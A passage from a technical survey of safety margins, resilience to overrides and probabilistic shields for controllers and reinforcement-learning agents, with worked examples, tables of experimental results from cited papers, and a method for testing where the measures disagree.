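| Any agent move | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Standing still only | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Slipping two positions down | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The margins are the same in all three cases because they depend only on the ordinary moves. Resilience exceeds the margin at five positions when the motor can only fail to start, and is below it at three when the agent can slip. If the designer allowed no overrides, resilience would be infinite at every winning position.

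Neider and colleagues left guidelines for modelling disturbances to future work. Samuel, Mallik and colleagues (2020), in *Resilient Abstraction-Based Controller Design*, automated part of this modelling for a simulated wheeled robot. They divided its continuous surroundings into a grid and computed which cells each action could lead to under ordinary disturbances to its motion of up to 0.05 in each direction. They then repeated the computation with occasional spikes of up to a chosen size d. If an action could reach a cell only with a spike, they added an override leading to that cell.

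In one experiment, the robot had to reach a target through either a narrow or a wide passage. Both were safe under ordinary disturbances. SCOTS, an existing tool, sent the robot through the narrow passage because it was shorter. The resilient controller sent it through the wide one at both spike sizes tested.

| Controller | Resilience values found | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| SCOTS, no spikes | – | 24 minutes |
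| Resilient, d = 0.5 | 16 | 7.4 hours |
| Resilient, d = 2 | 3 | 49 minutes |

Larger spikes produced fewer resilience values because fewer of them are needed to push the robot from the middle of the workspace into an obstacle. This probably explains the shorter computing time too, since the algorithm needs another pass for each new value. A harder task with two targets and several obstacles took 17 hours. The experiments compared planned routes and computing times but did not measure how often each controller fails when spikes occur. The designer still had to choose d, and the resilience values depend heavily on that choice.

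### Breaking points in random systems

*Resilient Strategies for Stochastic Systems* (Grover, Zubia and colleagues, 2026) extends resilience to systems in which actions have random results. A strategy must meet a requirement such as "stay safe with probability above p", and its breaking point is the number of overrides needed to push that probability down to p or lower. The paper uses this number because there may be no largest number of overrides that a strategy survives. For example, a strategy might survive any average number of overrides below 2.5 but fail at 2.5.

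An opponent decides when to override the agent and may do so at random. The worst-case breaking point is the smallest limit on overrides per play that lets the opponent break the strategy. The expected breaking point is the smallest average number of overrides per play that lets it do so. An opponent that never uses more than k overrides also averages at most k, so the expected breaking point can't be higher than the worst-case one.

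In the paper's example, the agent must reach a goal with probability above 0.4. The worst-case breaking point is 2 and the expected one is 1.1. The following game has the same two values. From the starting state, the agent's own move always leads to the goal. If the opponent overrides that move, the game goes to a dead end half the time and to a second state the other half. From the second state, the agent reaches the goal with probability 0.9, or 0.4 if the opponent overrides its move.

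With only one override per play, the opponent can reduce the chance of success to 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, which still meets the requirement. It therefore needs two overrides on some plays, but not on all of them. If it always overrides the first move and overrides the second with probability 0.2, the chance of success is

$$0.5 \times (0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.4) = 0.4$$

This breaks the strategy. The play reaches the second state half the time, so the average number of overrides is 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 1.1.

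The two values can be much further apart. Suppose each override causes a failure half the time and otherwise changes nothing, and the agent has to stay safe with probability above 0.001. The agent survives nine overrides with probability 1/512, or about 0.002, and ten with probability 1/1024, which is just below 0.001, so the worst-case breaking point is 10. The expected breaking point is only about 2, because half of the plays end at the first override and half of the rest at the second. If the agent only has to survive with positive probability, no fixed number of overrides can break the strategy, although an average of 2 can. Without randomness, resilience, when finite, is always smaller than the number of states.

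Grover and colleagues recommend the expected value when disturbances are frequent. For a guarantee they find the worst case more informative, since an average can hide rare situations in which a few overrides are enough. The choice also affects the cost of computing a breaking point for a safety requirement:

| Breaking point | For a given strategy | Highest over all strategies |
|---|---|---|
| Expected | Polynomial time | As hard as shortest-path games with random moves |
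| Worst case | Polynomial memory (PSPACE) | Polynomial memory (PSPACE) |

One linear program is enough to compute the expected value of a given strategy. Computing the worst case takes a series of linear programs, each allowing one more override than the last. The worst-case method finds the best strategy by solving quadratic programs instead, while current methods for the expected-value version of this problem only approximate the answer. An agent optimising the expected value may have to randomise but generally needs no memory, whereas an agent optimising the worst case may need to keep track of how many overrides the opponent has left.

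When the task is to reach a goal, an opponent may have to keep intervening forever to prevent it. For such tasks, Grover and colleagues measure the share of moves that the opponent has to override. If each override pushes a robot back one step and each free move takes it one step forward, the opponent must override half of the moves to keep it from the goal. This measure adds nothing in safety games, because the opponent can stop intervening once a failure occurs.

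### Costs and frequencies

All these counts give every override the same weight. If the agent on the ledge could slip by either one or two positions, both slips would count as 1, even if the longer one were far less likely. Grover and colleagues keep the weights equal partly because earlier work did and partly because setting precise weights takes detailed knowledge of the system. They note that a designer could assign different weights and add them up instead of counting overrides, but they leave the changes to their algorithms for future work.

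Resilience also doesn't depend on how the overrides are spaced. On the open line, three overrides in a row are fatal to an agent three steps from the edge. But if the agent has at least one free move after each override, it can step back every time and never get closer than two steps. It then survives any number of overrides, although its resilience is still 3.

Resilience also doesn't depend on how often the agent is exposed to danger. In the corridor, an override can do harm in only one round. Suppose another agent has to choose between a safe and a fatal door in every round, forever. Both agents have a resilience of 1, but the second will almost certainly fail eventually if there is a fixed chance of a fatal override in each round. Neider and colleagues describe a similar problem in tasks where the agent must keep visiting a risky state. All strategies that keep returning there are equally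 resilient, but one with more memory can visit less often, which leaves fewer chances for a disturbance to do harm.

A failure probability would separate these cases, but it requires a model of how often overrides occur. Samuel and colleagues add that a resilience of at least 1 shows that the agent is certain to succeed when no spikes occur, while a probability of success below 1 doesn't show whether it is.

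## Random environments and imperfect models

A safety game has no probabilities, so the margin doesn't measure how likely the play is to leave W. Margin and risk are linked if every round on the way to failure requires the agent to slip and each slip has the same probability p. The probability of failing by k slips in a row is then p^k, so each extra round of margin multiplies the risk by p.

A larger margin doesn't always mean a lower risk when p differs between states. Suppose one state is three slips from failure on dry ground, where each slip has a chance of 0.1, and another is six slips from failure on ice, where the chance is 0.5. The probabilities of slipping all the way to failure are 0.1³ = 0.001 and 0.5⁶ ≈ 0.016, so the state with twice the margin is about 16 times as risky.

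A state with a larger margin can also have a higher risk when many paths lead to failure. If each slip has probability 0.1, a state whose only path to failure takes three slips has a risk of 0.001. A state with twenty separate paths of four slips each, and none shorter, has a risk of 20 × 0.0001 = 0.002.

### Risk now and risk in the long run

Without wind, positions 3 to 8 on the ledge are winning and have margins from 1 to 6. Suppose the agent always tries to step up, but one move in ten takes it down instead.

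| | From position 3 | From position 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Margin | 1 | 6 |
| Chance of reaching position 2 within six rounds | 11% | 1 in a million |
| Average number of rounds until it reaches position 2 | 664,300 | 747,330 |

The margin predicts risk very well over six rounds but hardly matters over the long run, because an agent that starts at position 3 and survives the first few rounds soon climbs to the top and is then as safe as one that started there. Both agents will eventually fall, since the ledge has limited length and a long enough run of slips is certain to occur. A designer therefore has to choose a time horizon before comparing margins with failure probabilities.

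The margins in this table come from a game without slips. If the designer adds slips as environment moves, the environment can choose one in every round. Then no position is winning, so W is empty and every margin is 0, however unlikely the slips are.

Even when W isn't empty, a shield built from it may block almost every action. In *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) tested such a shield on a small grid with slippery cells and a pit. It allowed only 2% of the actions that a reward-seeking agent proposed.

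### Shields that allow some risk

A probabilistic shield replaces the environment player with known probabilities. The model is then a Markov decision process, or MDP, in which each action leads to each possible next state with a fixed chance. Let P(s, a) be the probability of avoiding the unsafe states if the agent takes action a in state s and then acts as safely as possible. In the version that Cano Córdoba adapts from work by Jansen and co-authors (2020), the shield allows a if

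$$P(s,a) \geq \lambda \cdot \max_b P(s,b)$$

The designer chooses λ between 0 and 1. At λ = 1 the shield allows only the safest actions, and at λ = 0 it allows every action.

This threshold is relative to the best available action. An absolute threshold requires P(s, a) ≥ λ. If λ = 0.6 and the best action has a 75% chance of staying safe, the absolute threshold blocks every action below 60%, while the relative one allows actions down to 45%. The absolute threshold is stricter where the agent is already in danger, but it can leave no allowed action. If the best chance were 50%, for example, it would block every action, and the shield would have to fall back on the safest one.

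Some shields compare probabilities of failure instead. If the safest action fails 10% of the time and the parameter is ½, the formula above allows any action that stays safe with probability at least 0.45, which means a risk of up to 55%. The version that Heck and colleagues describe allows at most twice the lowest possible risk, which is 20% here. It therefore allows no risk in a state where the agent could be perfectly safe.

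### Why a limit on each step doesn't limit the total

A shield can approve every action and still let the agent fail almost every time. Cano Córdoba shows this with an MDP in which only one state offers a choice, between two actions we can call "gamble" and "leave". Gambling leads to failure with some probability and otherwise returns the agent to the same state. Leaving carries a small risk of failure, but if the agent survives, it is safe forever.

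Suppose a gamble fails 10% of the time, leaving fails 1% of the time, and λ = 0.9. The best chance of staying safe is 0.99, by leaving at once. After one gamble it is 0.9 × 0.99, which is exactly 90% of the best, so the shield allows the gamble. The same is true after every return. If the agent gambles with probability q each time, its total risk is

$$1 - \frac{(1-q) \times 0.99}{1 - 0.9q}$$

| Probability of gambling each time | Total risk of failure |
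|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 0.5 | 10% |
| 0.9 | 48% |
| 0.99 | 91% |
| 1 | 100% |

Each check assumes that the agent will act as safely as possible from the next step on, but this agent keeps failing to do so. The same assumption is harmless in a safety game, because after any action that keeps the play in W, the agent can still stay safe and the shield can repeat the check in the next round. With probabilities, each approved action may use up some of the acceptable risk, and a shield without memory can't track how much is left.

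One remedy is to give the shield a risk budget. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) pairs each state with a budget, the highest failure probability still permitted from there. When the agent acts, it also chooses a budget for each possible next state. The average of these budgets, weighted by the probability of reaching each state, must not exceed the current budget, and no state's budget may be below the lowest failure probability achievable from that state.

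Suppose the gambler starts with a budget of 20%. The first gamble uses 10 percentage points. The other 10 have to cover only the 90% of plays that return, so the budget after a return is 0.1/0.9, or 11.1%. After a second gamble and return it is 1.2%, which covers leaving but not a third gamble. The total risk is 0.1 + 0.09 + 0.81 × 0.01 = 19.8%, within the limit.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that an agent behind this shield stays within its total budget both during and after training. The proof needs an upper bound on the lowest achievable risk in every state. Value iteration, the usual way to compute this risk, approaches it from below and could understate it if stopped early. They therefore use variants that approach it from above. The shield also requires the true probabilities of every transition that affects safety.

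### No perfect shield for a total risk limit

In a safety game, the shield built from W guarantees safety and never interferes with an agent that is already safe. Heck and colleagues prove that no shield can do both when the limit on total risk is strictly between 0 and 1.

In their example, the limit on the probability of failure is 50%, and a coin toss sends the agent to one of two rooms, each with a harmless action and a fatal one. An agent that would choose the fatal action in only one of the rooms fails half the time, which is within the limit, so the shield should not interfere. An agent that would choose it in both rooms always fails. When an agent chooses the fatal action in one room, the shield can't distinguish between the two kinds of agent, because it has no information about what the agent would have done in the other room. If the shield allows the fatal action in both rooms,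 the second kind of agent always fails, but if it blocks the action in either room, it interferes with an agent that meets the limit.

The best remaining option is a shield that is safe but couldn't allow anything more without becoming unsafe. Many shields fit this description. In the example, one allows the fatal action only in the left room and another only in the right. Heck and colleagues build such shields step by step, either from a log of the agent's past choices or between episodes while the agent runs. The shield must not change during an episode. Each approval of the fatal action is acceptable by itself, so a changing shield could approve it in whichever room the agent entered, and the agent would then always fail.

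These shields were compared with earlier ones on four benchmarks. The table gives the total risk for the reward-seeking agents, followed in brackets by the share of actions the shield allowed. The per-step shield blocks actions that raise the risk too much in a single step, and the log-based shield takes the agent's history into account.

| Benchmark | Limit | No shield | No-risk shield | Per-step shield | Log-based shield |
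|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slippery corridor | 10% | 12.5% | 0% (2%) | 0% (2%) | 10.0% (20%) |
| Power management | 1% | 47.9% | 0% (77%) | 47.9% (100%) | 1.0% (79%) |
| Drone, small grid | 20% | 24.0% | 0% (21%) | 24.0% (100%) | 20.0% (66%) |
| Drone, large grid | 20% | 91.2% | 0% (16%) | 13.9% (92%) | 20.0% (74%) |

On two benchmarks the per-step shield had no effect, and in the corridor it blocked as much as the no-risk shield. On the large drone grid the per-step shield had lower risk and blocked fewer actions than the log-based shield, but the method does not guarantee this. In the power-management task, where a device serves requests until its battery runs out, the log-based shield allowed only slightly more than the no-risk shield.

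### When the probabilities are unknown

Designers often know which transitions are possible but not how likely they are. They can then estimate each probability from data and give it an interval. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, compute intervals from a fixed set of recordings and base the shield on the worst values inside them. For an action observed N times, each interval extends

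$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta_T)}{2N}}$$

to either side of the estimate, where δ_T is the accepted chance that this interval misses the true value. If the designer wants 90% confidence in a model with 100 uncertain transitions, δ_T is 0.001. After 100 observations the estimate may then be off by 0.19, and after 10,000 by 0.019. Telling a 1% risk from a 5% risk therefore takes thousands of observations of the same action.

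The shield guarantees, with at least the chosen confidence, that every action it allows meets its threshold in the real environment. The threshold still applies to each step separately, so the gambler's problem remains. But the shield helped in a Pacman-like maze with two ghosts, where Galesloot and colleagues trained agents on 1,000 different datasets of each size. At every dataset size, the ten worst shielded agents had a better average score than the unshielded agents as a whole.

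Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, update the estimates while the agent learns. If an action's risk is between 10% and 30% and the limit is 20%, a cautious shield blocks the action and an optimistic one allows it. A cautious shield can keep blocking a safe action because the agent never gets to try it and collect the data that would show it is safe. Their agent therefore ignores the shield in one step out of twenty and picks an action at random.

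They also varied the shield's lookahead, with a risk limit of 5%. In one environment, the agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding but dangerous one, each 100 steps long. In another, it collects rewards near a gravity well that may drag it in.

| Steps ahead | Unsafe episodes, two roads | Unsafe episodes, gravity well | Reward, gravity well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 40.1% | 47.1% | 24.6 |
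| 50 | 40.1% | 13.2% | 19.4 |
| 75 | 40.1% | 6.9% | 13.6 |
| 100 | 0.0% | 4.0% | 8.3 |
| 200 | 0.0% | 1.5% | 1.2 |

On the two roads, a shield that looked 75 steps ahead was no better than no shield. Fixed look-ahead caused the same problem in the Atari experiments, although that shield searched for certain failure, while this one adds up probabilities. A long horizon is not enough by itself. In an aircraft collision task, about 8% of episodes were unsafe at every horizon, above the 5% limit. That shield often found no action that met the threshold and used the least bad one instead.

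Both methods assume that the designer knows the graph. The safety margin requires nothing else, so a designer can compute it before collecting any data. Margins can't replace the probabilities, but they can show where failure is only one or two moves away, and so where accurate probability estimates matter most.

### One missing move

An error in the graph can do more damage than an error in a probability. Suppose the top of the windless ledge has a trapdoor that the designer forgot to model. The environment can then drop the agent to 0 on its turn at position 8.

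| Position | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin without the trapdoor | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Margin with the trapdoor | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The position that looked safest is now among the most dangerous, and a shield that maximised the margin would have steered the agent towards it. Extra environment moves can lower a margin but never raise it, because they don't remove any existing path to failure. A model with too few environment moves can therefore overstate margins, and one with too many can understate them.

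Meira-Góes, Dardik and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Environmental Envelopes of Discrete Systems*, turn this into a measure of robustness. They look for sets of extra environment moves under which a system would still be safe, and keep those that can't be extended without losing safety. Trying every set is impractical because the number of sets grows exponentially with the size of the environment, so they translate the task into controller synthesis.

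Their main example is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine whose design flaw caused overdoses and several deaths. In the model, a nurse selects X-ray or electron mode, presses "enter", waits until the beam is ready and then fires it. The safety rule is that a metal part called the flattener must be in place whenever the machine fires X-rays. If the nurse follows the expected steps, both the Therac-25 and the older Therac-20 are safe, so ordinary verification finds no difference between them. But the Therac-20 tolerates every deviation that the Therac-25 does, and some others. This difference led the researchers to the software bug in the Therac-25, and once they had fixed it in the model, the two machines were equally robust.

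This measure produces a collection of sets rather than a number, so it can't always rank two systems. For example, one may tolerate a nurse who types too fast and the other a nurse who skips a step. When it can rank them, the ranking doesn't depend on a count of moves.

### Time steps and grids

Margins converted from rounds to seconds can be compared across models with different time steps, but the time step also affects which failures each model can represent. In a model with half-second rounds, a car at 20 m/s travels 10 metres per round. If the designer checks for collisions only at the end of each round, the car can pass through a pedestrian between two safe states.

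The grid's cell size also affects the margin. Suppose a robot is 13 metres from a cliff and can move up to 1.5 metres per round, so it needs nine moves to fall. If the model records only which 2-metre cell the robot is in, and allows for every position within that cell, the robot might cross into the next cell with each move, so the margin is 7. With 4-metre cells, the margin is 4. No conversion factor corrects for this, because the error depends on how the cell size compares with the length of a move.

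When a grid doesn't account for every position, rounding errors can leave the shield with no allowed action, as occasionally happened in the CARLA driving tests by Cano Córdoba and colleagues. This can occur when the model rounds a car's next position to a cell inside W but the real car ends up one cell further on, outside W. A large margin doesn't guarantee protection against such errors, because it limits only how fast the play can approach a lost state through moves in the model, and a rounding error isn't one of those moves.

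### Margins as the size of a push

An alternative is to measure how far something could push the system off course. Ait Si, Girard and Saoud (2026), in *Specification-aware Robustness Margins for Symbolic Controllers*, do this for controllers that divide a continuous space into cells. Their model treats a cell as a possible next state whenever the system might touch it, which avoids the rounding problem. For a cell q and an action v, let R(q, v) be the region that the system could reach in one step. The margin is the largest distance by which this region can grow in every direction without leaving W:

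$$\gamma(q,v) = \sup\{\varepsilon \geq 0 : R(q,v) + B_\varepsilon \subseteq W\}$$

Here B_ε contains all displacements of size at most ε. If every push is smaller than the margin of the cell and action where it occurs, the system stays in W forever, even with a push at every step. A graph-distance margin of k does not guarantee this, because k bad rounds are enough to use it up.

The two kinds of margin can rank states differently. Suppose a slow robot stands 0.5 metres from a cliff and moves 0.1 metres per round, while a fast one stands 4 metres away and moves 2 metres per round. The slow robot has a margin of five moves and the fast one has two. A gust that pushes each robot 1 metre toward the cliff sends only the slow one over the edge.

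Ait Si and colleagues tested their measure on an object that has to stay within a fixed range of positions and speeds. They compared it with an older measure of how large a push can be before any transition in the model changes, even a harmless one. The table gives the largest margin found anywhere in the space, with five possible control inputs.

| Number of cells | 1,600 | 3,200 | 6,400 | 12,800 |
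|---|---|---|---|---|
| New measure | 0.899 | 0.975 | 1.35 | 1.5 |
| Older measure | 0.118 | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0.031 |

With smaller cells, a smaller push is enough to reach a new cell, so the older measure shrinks. The new measure grows because a finer grid wastes less of the safe space. It still depends on the grid, rising by two thirds over this range. The designer can at least interpret the change, since each value is a guaranteed tolerance for the real system and a finer grid gave a better guarantee.

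The measure depends on the choice of units because it applies the same limit to position and speed. A margin of 1.5 covers a push of 1.5 units of distance or a change of 1.5 units of speed. If the designer measured time in minutes instead of seconds, the numbers for speed would become 60 times larger while those for position stayed the same. The margins of different states could then change by different factors, which could change how the states rank.

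### Testing where the measures disagree

A designer can check whether the margin is a good guide for a particular system:

1. Compute the margin of every winning state, along with its delay tolerance, its resilience and its probability of failure over a chosen time. Add the tolerated push if the system is continuous.
2. List the pairs of states that the margin ranks one way and another measure ranks the other way. Record what share of all pairs they make up.
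3. Start many runs from both states of each pair, with the same agent and the same disturbance.
4. Count the failures, and see which measure predicted them.

The disturbance has to match the measure under test. These pairs from earlier examples show what to run:

| State with the larger margin | State with the smaller margin | Disturbance | State expected to do better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor to the two-door room (11) | Fork with lanes of five rounds (6) | Delay of one round | Fork |
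| Corridor to one fatal door (10) | Open line, three steps from the edge (3) | One override at the worst moment | Open line |
| Six slips from failure on ice (6) | Three slips from failure on dry ground (3) | Random slips | Dry ground |
| Slow robot (5) | Fast robot (2) | Push of 1 metre | Fast robot |

The designer should run these pairs in a more detailed simulator or on the real system, where errors in the model can also cause failures. Running them in the safety game itself would only repeat the calculation. Some runs should be without the shield, since a working shield might prevent every failure and leave nothing to compare. The designer can count interventions in the shielded runs.

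The share of disagreeing pairs matters as much as the outcome. Even if the margin is wrong about every disagreement, it may still be a good substitute that takes less computation if only one pair in a thousand disagrees. In Cano Córdoba's experiments the margin and the delay tolerance were equal most of the time, which suggests that disagreements may be rare in some games. The designer should also repeat the first two steps with a different time step and grid. If a pair changes order, the original ranking may reflect the model rather than the situation.

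Estimating the risk of a rare failure takes many runs. A thousand runs from each state would produce about one failure on the dry ground, where the risk is 0.001, and about sixteen on the ice, where it is 0.016. That is enough to tell the two states apart. For risks near one in a million, the designer would need millions of runs, or a simulator that makes slips more frequent and then corrects the estimate for the change.

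### Worst time to collision

Driving research has a measure similar to the margin, called the worst time to collision. It is the time until two road users would meet if both headed for a crash as fast as they could, whereas the ordinary time to collision assumes that both keep their present course and speed. The worst time to collision is measured in seconds, so it doesn't depend on how a designer divides time into rounds.

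Suppose two cars drive at 15 m/s, one 30 metres behind the other, and each can speed up or slow down by 2 m/s every second. The ordinary time to collision is infinite because the gap isn't closing. If the rear car accelerates while the front car brakes, they collide after 3.9 seconds, in the eighth half-second round. But after two rounds, the rear car is doing 17 m/s and the front car 13 m/s, with 28 metres between them. If both then brake fully, the rear car needs 30 metres more than the front car to stop, so a crash is unavoidable if the front car keeps braking. The margin counts rounds until the first lost state, so it is 2. A driver who relied on the worst time to collision would think they had almost four seconds to react, but they have less than one.

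Assuming that both sides want a crash also produces false alarms. Suppose two cars are about to pass each other on a country road, each travelling at 20 m/s, 28 metres apart, with 2 metres between their lanes. If each swerved towards the other at 4 m/s², they would collide in 0.7 seconds, but drivers routinely pass each other like this and hardly any of them crash.

A comparison with recorded near misses would therefore have to include ordinary traffic. A researcher could take the value three seconds before each near miss and compare it with values from uneventful moments on similar roads at similar speeds. If the values were just as low in the uneventful moments, the measure would be useless as a warning, even if it was low before every near miss.
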